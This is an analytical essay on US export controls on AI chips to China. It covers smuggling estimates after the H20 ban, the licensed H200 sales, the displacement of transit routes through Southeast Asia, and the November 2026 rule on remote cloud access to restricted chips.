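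The United States tightened its controls in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that H20 sales to China needed a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government later said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", but in practice it lasted about three months. In July officials assured Nvidia that they would grant the licences, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Bloomberg that the H20 restrictions had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, as Hawkins reports.

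The episode is more useful as evidence because the government lifted the ban in connection with trade talks. That makes it close to a natural experiment, in which a policy changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. If the government had lifted the ban because smuggling was out of control, it would be hard to tell whether the policy change had affected smuggling or the other way round.

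The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during these months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them.

China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or more than 40,000 per quarter on average. The chips that the Financial Times traced had about as much raw computing power as an average quarter's H20 imports but cost less than a third as much. Buyers who wanted H20s to run finished models, the chip's main strength, regained much less of the capacity they had lost.

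Much of the $1 billion might have gone to smugglers even without the ban, so it doesn't show that they replaced nearly all the lost computing power, which would mean a leakage rate close to 100%. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that about 52,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally in the last three months of 2024, before the ban, which is more than the Financial Times found during it. The two figures aren't comparable, because Epoch AI includes smuggling that nobody noticed, while the newspaper counted only what its reporters could trace. No count like the newspaper's exists for the months before April. Epoch AI's higher total for 2025 isn't independent evidence that smuggling rose, because Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers during the ban partly because of the newspaper's report.

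Nvidia's B200 was also reaching the market that spring, and the Financial Times described it as the chip that Chinese buyers wanted most and could most easily find. Nvidia had never been allowed to sell it in China, so many of its buyers would have gone to smugglers even if they could have got an H20. The newspaper's $1 billion figure may also include some of the $510 million of Super Micro servers, which allegedly came from a scheme that was already running in 2024. Some of those orders probably predate the ban.

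Events after July don't clearly separate these causes. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first. But China then restricted H20 imports, legal sales didn't resume, and it is unclear whether the illegal market recovered. The initial fall may also have been a pause while buyers waited to see if they could soon get chips legally. The H20 ban probably increased smuggling, but the evidence doesn't support any particular estimate of how much.

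### Missing imports

There is better evidence on a more ordinary kind of evasion, that of import taxes. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004) compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Without evasion or recording errors, the two should match. Across 1,663 products in 1998, more goods were missing from the Chinese records when the tax on them was higher, with the gap about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax.

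Importers did much of this by declaring a heavily taxed product as a similar one with a lower tax. In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates on closely related pieces of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and Fisman and Wei found that the gap in the records was 64% larger for the most heavily taxed pieces. In 1997 the Chinese government removed this incentive by introducing uniform rates for furniture, and the 64% difference fell to about 3%.

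Taxes below about 34% had little effect on evasion, but evasion rose sharply above that level, possibly because it has a fixed cost that a small saving doesn't justify. The same may be true of chip smuggling. A shell company and a false lease cost about the same whether the chips sell for 10% or 100% above the legal price. A somewhat stricter control might therefore lead to a lot of smuggling even if a mild one led to hardly any.

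Fisman and Wei's estimates also imply that higher tax rates didn't increase evasion for products that importers could bring in free of tariffs, apparently because importers used the legal route when it was cheap.

The direction of the effect is a better guide to chip smuggling than the 3% figure. The data are noisy, partly because Chinese customs often recorded goods from elsewhere as coming from Hong Kong, and tax rates explain only a small part of the differences between products. A tariff also leaves the product legal, so an importer can understate its value at the border and still collect it openly, while a chip smuggler has to hide the customer.

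### Whether legal sales starve smugglers

If removing a legal product increases smuggling, allowing one should reduce it. In the approach Becker and colleagues describe, a government legalises a product, taxes it at slightly less than the extra cost of supplying it illegally, and keeps punishing anyone who evades the tax. Legal sellers can then undercut illegal ones. In the earlier example, a smuggled chip costs 2.0 and a legal one costs 1 before tax. A tax a little below 100% would put the smugglers out of business, and buyers would take hardly any more chips than they did under the ban.

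In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. He said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and keep American firms ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Legal sales at that price should also hurt smugglers, since a customer who can buy legally at 1.25 times the normal price has no reason to pay a smuggler double the normal price.

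Buyers would take more chips at a 25% premium than at a 100% premium. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, they would take 26% more, and with an elasticity of −1.5, about twice as many. China would therefore end up with more computing power than before, even if smuggling disappeared completely.

The US government limited how many H200 chips could go to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include customer screening, independent tests in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. Such limits hold down the total, but they also leave smugglers with customers, because buyers whom the government turns down still want chips and nobody can legally buy a B200 in China.

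Smuggled B200s may cost less than legal H200s for the same computing power. The chips that the Financial Times traced sold for about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, using Epoch AI's conversion. An H200 has roughly the computing power of one H100. It would cost about $31,000 with the 25% charge if its base price were $25,000, the price of an H100 in two of the cases on Epoch AI's list. This comparison is rough and leaves out the H200's larger memory, but it suggests that legal sales of an older chip may take less business from smugglers than the markup on a single chip implies.

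#### Approvals and deliveries

The number of approved chips is large enough to matter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The requests covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

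That is about three times Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in all of 2025. Measured by computing power, the ratio is a little under two, because about half the smuggled chips were probably from the more powerful B200 generation.

Very few of the approved chips arrived in the first months. In late December, Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s before mid-February. On 24 February, David Peters of BIS told a congressional committee that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy, but Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that none had received a chip. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same committee that there had been "very few shipments", the South China Morning Post reported. The committee's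 documents still listed the approved orders described in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* as "not shipped".

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. This estimate is consistent with a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more. About 600,000 more H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, had withheld its approval.

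The idea that legal sales take customers from smugglers has hardly been tested. Smuggling in early 2026 is not evidence against it, because buyers could not get H200s legally then. The legal sales in the autumn were too small and too recent to show up in any published estimate of smuggling.

#### The case for and against the sales

Supporters of the sales still have a reasonable case. A licensed chip has a known buyer, and the American government receives money that would otherwise go to a smuggler. According to FDD, Kessler has said that buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of the purchase, whereas a smuggler's customer accepts no conditions, though he didn't say whether any inspections had taken place. If legal sales also took revenue from people who run front companies, they would have less to spend on moving the chips that remain banned.

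Opponents argue more simply that the approved chips would give China more computing power than smuggling did. If Nvidia and AMD delivered all 879,000, they would add more than the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025. The policy might look successful if judged by leakage, because legal sales don't count as leakage, but it would do little to restrict China's supply, which was the original aim.

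Some approved buyers are also the kind of company the controls were meant to stop. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to the Chinese military. Outlook India reports that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks. The department says its January rule added significant security requirements, and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

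Legal sales might also supply the illegal market directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts to handle sales to Chinese companies. It doesn't claim those firms diverted any of the chips. But once an H200 is in China, American officials depend on inspections to learn whether the approved buyer still has it, and reselling it there is not a crime.

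If legal sales hurt smugglers, the effect should appear in prices fairly quickly. If Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, the price of a smuggled H200 should fall towards the legal price, unless most of the remaining buyers are companies that can't get a licence. If the price of a smuggled B200 also fell, that would be more interesting, because it would suggest that buyers regard the H200 as a real substitute and that legal sales of an older chip can reduce smuggling of the newer one.

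## Where trade moves when one route is closed

The price of a smuggled chip also depends on how many routes there are into China. If officials close one, smugglers can use another at a higher cost, so part of the trade moves instead of stopping. The drug-policy scholar Peter Reuter calls this displacement the "balloon effect". *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applies the term to metals.

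A smuggler who can no longer ship through Malaysia may try another country, wait until inspectors lose interest, switch to a different chip, or keep the same route and change the paperwork. Several of these can happen at once. When the H20 became unavailable in 2025, some buyers probably turned to smuggled B200s, changing both product and seller.

Moving a smuggling route to a new country takes money and time, because the smuggler needs a bank, a freight firm and a front company there, and the company needs a believable reason to buy servers. An order for 500 servers from a country with hardly any data centres would make even a careless seller suspicious, which rules out many countries as transit points.

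Suppose smugglers send 60 chips through country A and 40 through country B. If customs officers close the route through A and B's traffic rises to 70, half of A's trade has moved to B and total smuggling has fallen by 30%. An official who counted only A's traffic would claim to have stopped 60 chips, and a critic who counted only B's would conclude that smuggling had risen by 75%.

Even if all 60 chips had moved to route B, buyers would probably be worse off, because smugglers would already have been using B for everything if it had been cheaper and safer. The exception is a route that smugglers didn't know about until the crackdown made them look for one.

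### A network with many transit countries

Economic theory predicts that smugglers will take the cheapest open route, so the effect of closing that route depends on how much the next cheapest costs. Suppose smugglers must charge 1.50 times the manufacturer's price to break even on a route through country A, 1.60 times through B, 1.65 times through C and 2.00 times through D. Each route can carry any number of chips, and buyers have a fixed budget.

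| Routes closed | Price | Chips delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 100 |
| B and C | 1.50 | 100 |
| A | 1.60 | 94 |
| A and B | 1.65 | 91 |
| A, B and C | 2.00 | 75 |

Closing A stops six chips, adding B stops three more, and adding C stops another 16, because the smugglers then have no good substitutes left. Before C is closed, the policy looks like a failure. This is a reason to act against similar countries together, but it depends on D being a much worse route for smugglers. If a fifth country offered a price of 1.70, closing A, B and C would still leave buyers with 88 chips.

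Routes have limited capacity. A country that imports far more servers than its data centres can hold attracts attention, so each route gets riskier as its traffic grows, and smugglers have a reason to spread their shipments. Closing one route makes the others more crowded and expensive, so usually only some of the blocked trade moves to them.

### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the catching and sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the country's fisheries service to test ways of enforcing the ban. Their sample included 280 outdoor markets, served by 106 groups of sellers who move between neighbourhoods and usually return to the same place twice a week.

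Some areas got inspections with penalties, some got a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake, some got both and some got neither. The researchers also randomly varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. Because sellers were unlikely to admit to breaking the law, the researchers sent mystery shoppers who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

Hake sales fell about twice as much in the areas with an intervention as in those without one. But many sellers adapted by taking the fish off display and selling it to customers who asked, or by keeping it on ice and claiming it had been caught in August. Visits on a predictable schedule had little effect.

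When inspectors visited more often, sellers learned their routine sooner and got better at hiding the fish. The researchers had expected frequent visits to stop sellers from moving their trade to other days or nearby markets, but the visits led sellers to change their methods instead. Less frequent, unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales, even counting the hidden fish.

The consumer campaign was about two-thirds as effective as the unpredictable inspections. It has no obvious equivalent for chips, since a laboratory that pays double for a smuggled server is unlikely to be swayed by such a campaign.

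The result on predictable visits applies better to AI chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant helped prepare replica servers for a government inspection. An inspector may visit a data centre only once in several years, so its owner learns more slowly than a fish seller, but has far more money to spend on preparing. However, servers, unlike fish, should still be there when an inspector makes a second, unannounced visit.

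Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak also cite two studies in which displacement appears to have cancelled the benefit. In one, intensive policing moved crime to nearby areas without reducing violent crime overall. In the other, when Ecuador's tax authority obtained better information on companies' revenue, the companies raised their reported costs to match.

### Drug routes, Hong Kong and Russian ports

Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) is a closer comparison because it deals with a network of routes. Dell compared Mexican towns where the conservative PAN party, which led the campaign against traffickers, narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. These towns should otherwise be much alike. She then used a model of traffickers' routes to predict where drugs would go after a PAN victory. Violence rose in the towns PAN won and along the predicted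 alternative routes. Displacement was therefore partly predictable, and it brought violence to places that had not chosen the crackdown. The study is less informative about how much trafficking stopped, because nobody can observe the total.

Evasion is also easier through some places than others. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), Raymond Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Shang-Jin Wei found that the higher China's tariff on a good, the more likely it was to arrive through Hong Kong rather than directly, although the detour had no legal tax advantage. They concluded that middlemen in Hong Kong may make tariffs easier to evade. If so, closing an established hub could disrupt evasion more than the availability of other routes would suggest, because its contacts and expertise take time to rebuild elsewhere.

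After Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, their exports to Russia's neighbours in the Caucasus and Central Asia rose sharply. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023) that the increase was larger for sanctioned goods, as one would expect if traders were sending them on to Russia.

Trade can also appear to have moved when it has only become harder to see. Jung (2025), in *Watching Trade from Space*, estimated activity at Russian ports from satellite radar, night-time lights and port characteristics. After the sanctions, only ports in the Far East gained relative to Russian ports as a whole. But at Baltic and Black Sea ports, radar detected a lot of activity missing from ships' position broadcasts. The ratio of radar activity to broadcast activity roughly doubled there, while it barely changed in the east. Ships in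 the west were apparently switching off their transponders, so estimates based on broadcasts alone would have overstated the move east.

Jung's method is fairly rough. In tests on American and European ports, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.71. Satellite coverage of Russian ports also fell when a satellite failed two months before the sanctions. Still, data on chip shipments can mislead in the same way. If declared chip shipments through Malaysia fall, smugglers may have left the country, or they may have stayed and declared the chips as something else.

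It is also a mistake to treat every new trade route as evasion. The Business Times' *Firms transhipping through Singapore must declare the true country of origin* describes a White House report on Chinese goods that reach the United States through third countries to avoid tariffs. The report estimated this trade at $40 billion to $303 billion a year and admitted that companies may have moved some of their production for legitimate reasons. Because the range is so wide even for ordinary goods, analysts are unlikely to be able to measure the volume of rerouted chips directly from trade statistics.

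### Why Singapore and Malaysia became transit points

To stop transshipment, BIS extended the licence requirement for chips in October 2023 to countries including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia remained outside the requirement for another three years, and most of the known diversion cases went through one of them.

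This suggests displacement but doesn't prove it. Those countries were also building data centres, and National Law Review points out that a company had little reason to smuggle chips into China if it could apparently rent them out to Chinese customers legally. The 2023 licence requirement may also not have ended smuggling through the countries it covered. Vietnam was on the routes that C4ADS identified between 2023 and 2025, though some of those shipments may have come before the requirement.

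Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. Because it is normal for chips to be billed in Singapore and delivered elsewhere, an order meant to evade export controls doesn't stand out.

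The chips physically arrive in Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 but had few checks. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that importers need no licence for AI chips and that data centres don't have to tell the government who uses them. People in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That figure covers rentals, so it shows Chinese demand in Malaysia, not how many chips have left the country.

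### The five-country licence

The American government closed several routes on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". None of the smuggling cases described above went through Brazil, so BIS may have included it to block a route before smugglers used it.

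The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, and it also covers resale within the five countries. A Singapore company that wants to sell a server to another company in Singapore needs permission from the US government, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. The resale rule could be the most useful part of the requirement, because in several known cases the chips disappeared after a later sale or shipment that the manufacturer knew nothing about.

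Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that BIS will review applications case by case, considering how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A country can therefore get chips more easily by enforcing controls on them better.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS every month. American cloud companies run many of the region's largest data centres, and American courts can reach their parent companies. But American ownership alone is weak evidence that a recipient will comply, since Alan Hao Hsu and Greg Lui both ran American companies.

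The exemption will probably also change who owns the region's chips. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips to suffer more than firms that rent from an American cloud provider. Some legal business will therefore move to American companies, regardless of what happens to smuggling.

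BIS also tried to discourage trade from shifting to other countries. It said it would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and might restrict imports from them, require new licences or lower their status under American export rules. People and companies involved could end up on the Entity List. The commerce secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. For the United Arab Emirates, Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement that exempts only deals among companies approved in advance.

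In the four-route example, the threat is meant to make route D expensive before smugglers start using it. A government that wants to keep buying chips without licences has a reason to check its importers now. The threat is less convincing against a large trading partner, because import restrictions would hurt American companies too. BIS would also have to distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that knows too little to stop it.

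### What the transit countries say

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wants the United States to provide a list of buyers so that customs officers can monitor whether the equipment leaves the country.

Malaysia already had a rule against re-exports. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reported that in July 2025 Malaysia announced that US-made high-performance AI chips would need a permit when "entering or leaving" the country. In practice the permits seem to apply only to chips that leave. Smugglers won't apply for them, and without import records, customs officers can't easily tell that chips are missing.

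The planned remedy is a law that would require data centres to disclose, among other things, how many restricted chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the article, says that many operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and that those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. Even if operators declared everything they knew, some information about who uses the chips would be missing.

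Johari also objects, in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, that he has seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants re-exported chips, and that "We cannot simply accuse". His caution is reasonable, since Megaspeed, whose Malaysian arm was the main subject of the questions, has not been charged. But if the American prosecutors in the Lui case are right, at least one Malaysian official already had a written admission of a diversion.

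Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, and on 12 November 2026 the authorities there also complained that they had received little information or help from the Americans. If BIS is willing to share more, doing so should take almost no extra effort, because the new licence applications and monthly reports should give it much of the buyer list that Malaysia wants.

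Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it can act against false declarations under its own law. Wong has offered to help American officials carry out checks, and says the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips. That knowledge covers the 1% of Nvidia's chips in use there, but it doesn't help much with the far larger number that companies buy through Singapore and send elsewhere.

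These governments have a lot at stake. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian bank CIMB thinks the restrictions could, in a worst case, take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia would comply. The country needs American chips to fill its new data centres, but if the industry's estimate is right, very strict enforcement would drive away customers who use half of them.

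### The next routes

By early December 2026, reports described delays but no new smuggling route. The Business Times wrote that shipments to Singapore were stalling while companies studied the requirements. Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries, though Singapore's government said this was unconfirmed. Hendrichs expected new projects to be "months" late. Such a pause affects both honest and dishonest buyers, so it provides little evidence about whether smuggling has moved to other routes.

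Smuggling could plausibly move to India, because C4ADS had already found restricted chips passing through it and the five-country requirement doesn't cover it. But India has legitimate demand for chips, so a rise in its imports would not show that smugglers had moved there.

Smugglers may also change methods without changing countries. The licence requirement seriously hinders schemes like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro and Lui cases, because BIS will now examine the declared customer. It does much less to stop someone like Hsu, who hid what he was exporting and ignored a licence requirement. Smugglers who relied on respectable paperwork may therefore switch to mislabelling their goods, though this is probably harder with thousands of servers.

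Court cases will be slow to show any of this. Lui's arrest came two to three years after the alleged shipments, and a similar delay would put the first prosecutions over new routes in 2028 or 2029. Prices in China should change much sooner. If the price of a smuggled B200 rises and stays high, the new routes are probably worse than the old ones. If it rises for a few months and then falls back, smugglers may have found good substitutes, though more legal supply or weaker demand could have the same effect.

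### Training where the rules are looser

Companies can also move lawfully. If a country requires safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer can train the model in another country. Papers on compute governance call this regulatory flight.

Whether a developer moves a training run abroad to avoid required tests depends on how the cost of moving compares with the cost of the tests. Suppose the tests add $5 million to the cost of a run, and renting chips abroad adds $8 million. The developer would stay, but it would leave if the tests also caused a delay that cost it $10 million. Code and data are easy to send abroad, but a large run needs thousands of connected chips in one place, and few countries have enough to spare.

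Whether a developer can escape a rule by moving also depends on what the rule applies to. A developer can escape a rule about computers in one country by using computers in another. That doesn't work if the rule applies to every company with its headquarters in the country, or to every model sold there. American chip controls follow the hardware and the buyer's ultimate parent, so they are harder to escape by moving than a purely local rule.

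The nearest thing to evidence comes from Chinese companies. Wong reported that in June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry was looking into media reports that one of them had used servers in Malaysia to train large language models. This suggests training can cross borders when the reason is strong enough. But these companies went abroad because they couldn't buy the chips at home, which is a much stronger reason than avoiding a safety test. There seems to be no published measurement of how many developers have moved, or would move, to avoid rules on training.

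A single permissive country with enough chips could undermine everyone else's rules, much as one cheap route keeps the price of smuggling down. But that country's chips would probably be American designs, so the US government could make further supplies conditional on stricter rules. The five-country licence gives it that power over those possible havens, though BIS has so far justified the licence by the risk of diversion, not by how the countries regulate training.

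## Renting restricted chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips may still be able to rent access to them in Malaysia or Japan. A data-centre operator there buys and owns the chips, and keeps them in the building it named when it bought them. The customer's engineers use an account to upload programs and training data and download the results. If they train a model, they can copy its weights to China.

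TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese AI laboratories lease this capacity from non-Chinese operators. Before November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy a server with advanced chips, but it could apparently rent the same server from a non-Chinese owner there without one.

Renting suits some buyers better than others. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, while rented chips are enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. Renters also depend on the data centre operator. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that developers have discussed using Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where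 they would share capacity and might have to wait for the operator to install it.

### Why renting was generally lawful

American export law covers shipments of goods and transfers of software and technology. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The data centre's operator sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, so there is no export to license.

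Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan explains that BIS has no authority over sales to companies operating there, even those with foreign parent companies, because those sales are not exports.

Other rules still barred companies from knowingly supporting prohibited weapons programmes or military-intelligence work, and sanctions lists restricted dealings with particular customers. Mondaq reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a red flag for such uses. BIS added that a foreign company whose training work could support those uses might be added to the Entity List, but it did not ban such work outright.

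In November 2026 BIS claimed that some of these rentals had needed a licence since 2023. The 2023 control covers chips shipped "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that these words had always included chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly. BIS also applied them to any data centre where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It told companies to report their own past violations.

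BIS can reconcile this with its older advice up to a point. The advice was about the service of providing computing power, whereas the 2023 control is about the shipment of chips. If an operator orders a cluster to fill one Chinese tenant's contract, the chips can reasonably be described as "for" that tenant. The 50% line is harder to defend, because the clause Holland & Knight quotes contains no percentage. National Law Review calls the reinterpretation "regulatory prestidigitation", and WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

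An operator with a large Chinese tenant might reduce any penalty by reporting itself, but it would be admitting to a violation that a court might not have recognised.

Nvidia has reportedly set the same 50% limit. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that the company would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. The report appeared a day after BIS released its rule, and it is unclear whether BIS or Nvidia chose 50% first.

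### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Journalists have described several large deals. The table converts three of them into H100-equivalents, treating all the chips as B200s, and compares them with the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,200 | 7 |
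| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 34,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance, TikTok's parent company | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 82,000 | 108 |

Tan describes the first two, and puts the Tencent deal at $1.2 billion. The third comes from w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also mentions 500 GPUs, probably meaning racks, since 500 racks of 72 chips hold exactly 36,000. Aolani said in March 2026 that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4% of the deal, so most of this capacity was still only planned.

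Some analysts doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. The ByteDance deal, however, is nearly 16 times as large, and Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia.

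*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the total rented by Chinese customers. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services leaves about 16 million, removing capacity used by American frontier laboratories leaves 11 million, and a deduction for buyers outside the big cloud companies leaves 9 million. Chinese customers would have to rent every chip on the open market to reach that figure, so it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

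The lower end is based on reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million. The three deals in the table add up to 121,000, so even the lower figure depends mostly on other contracts, and some of the capacity it includes may not have been running yet.

These estimates suggest that Chinese companies rent at least about as much computing power as smugglers have brought into the country. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. King says that even a modest share of the American cloud could raise China's computing power by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's figure would raise it by at least 80%. Those percentages seem to exclude smuggled chips from the starting total. ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals adds about 56% to the computing power of all the chips it thinks are inside China.

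How much of this is leakage depends on why the companies went abroad. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, an OODAloop article that also relays the Financial Times, reports that offshore training increased steadily after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. One operator in Singapore called the move "an obvious choice" and said it was "all legally compliant". The timing suggests that the restriction caused part of the growth, but customers also wanted better chips than the H20.

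### The November 2026 control

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, makes the supplier of a chip responsible for finding out who will rent it. For example, an American server builder can normally send servers to a data centre in Japan without a licence, but it now needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies.

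Those companies are the ones whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in all. The Entity List currently covers subsidiaries less thoroughly, because BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027 the rule that would extend a listing to companies at least half owned by a listed one, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

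The server builder then has to add up the computing power that all covered customers can use at the data centre. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, meaning the sum of the TPP of the individual chips. For H100s, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

Access to 758 H100s is therefore enough to require a licence. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would also exceed the threshold, as would five racks of 72 B200s each. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

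The threshold applies to the capacity a customer can use at any one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,000 for five weeks far exceeds it, although both get about the same amount of computation. The rule therefore restricts quick, large training runs better than slow ones.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its servers among several buildings. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The links can be digital, so the buildings may be in different countries.

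According to Holland & Knight, a licence may also be necessary when a Chinese company's access is indirect, for example when the data centre's direct customer is a British company that trains models for a Chinese one. BIS applies the same reasoning to a customer that supplies models to a Chinese company, which brings the rule close to controlling access to finished models.

#### What the seller has to know

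BIS has made it difficult for a server builder to claim that it did not know of a prohibited use. The builder must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the builder knows of a prohibited use unless the builder resolves the doubt before shipping.

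This is stricter than the ordinary knowledge standard, but a false customer list may still look complete.

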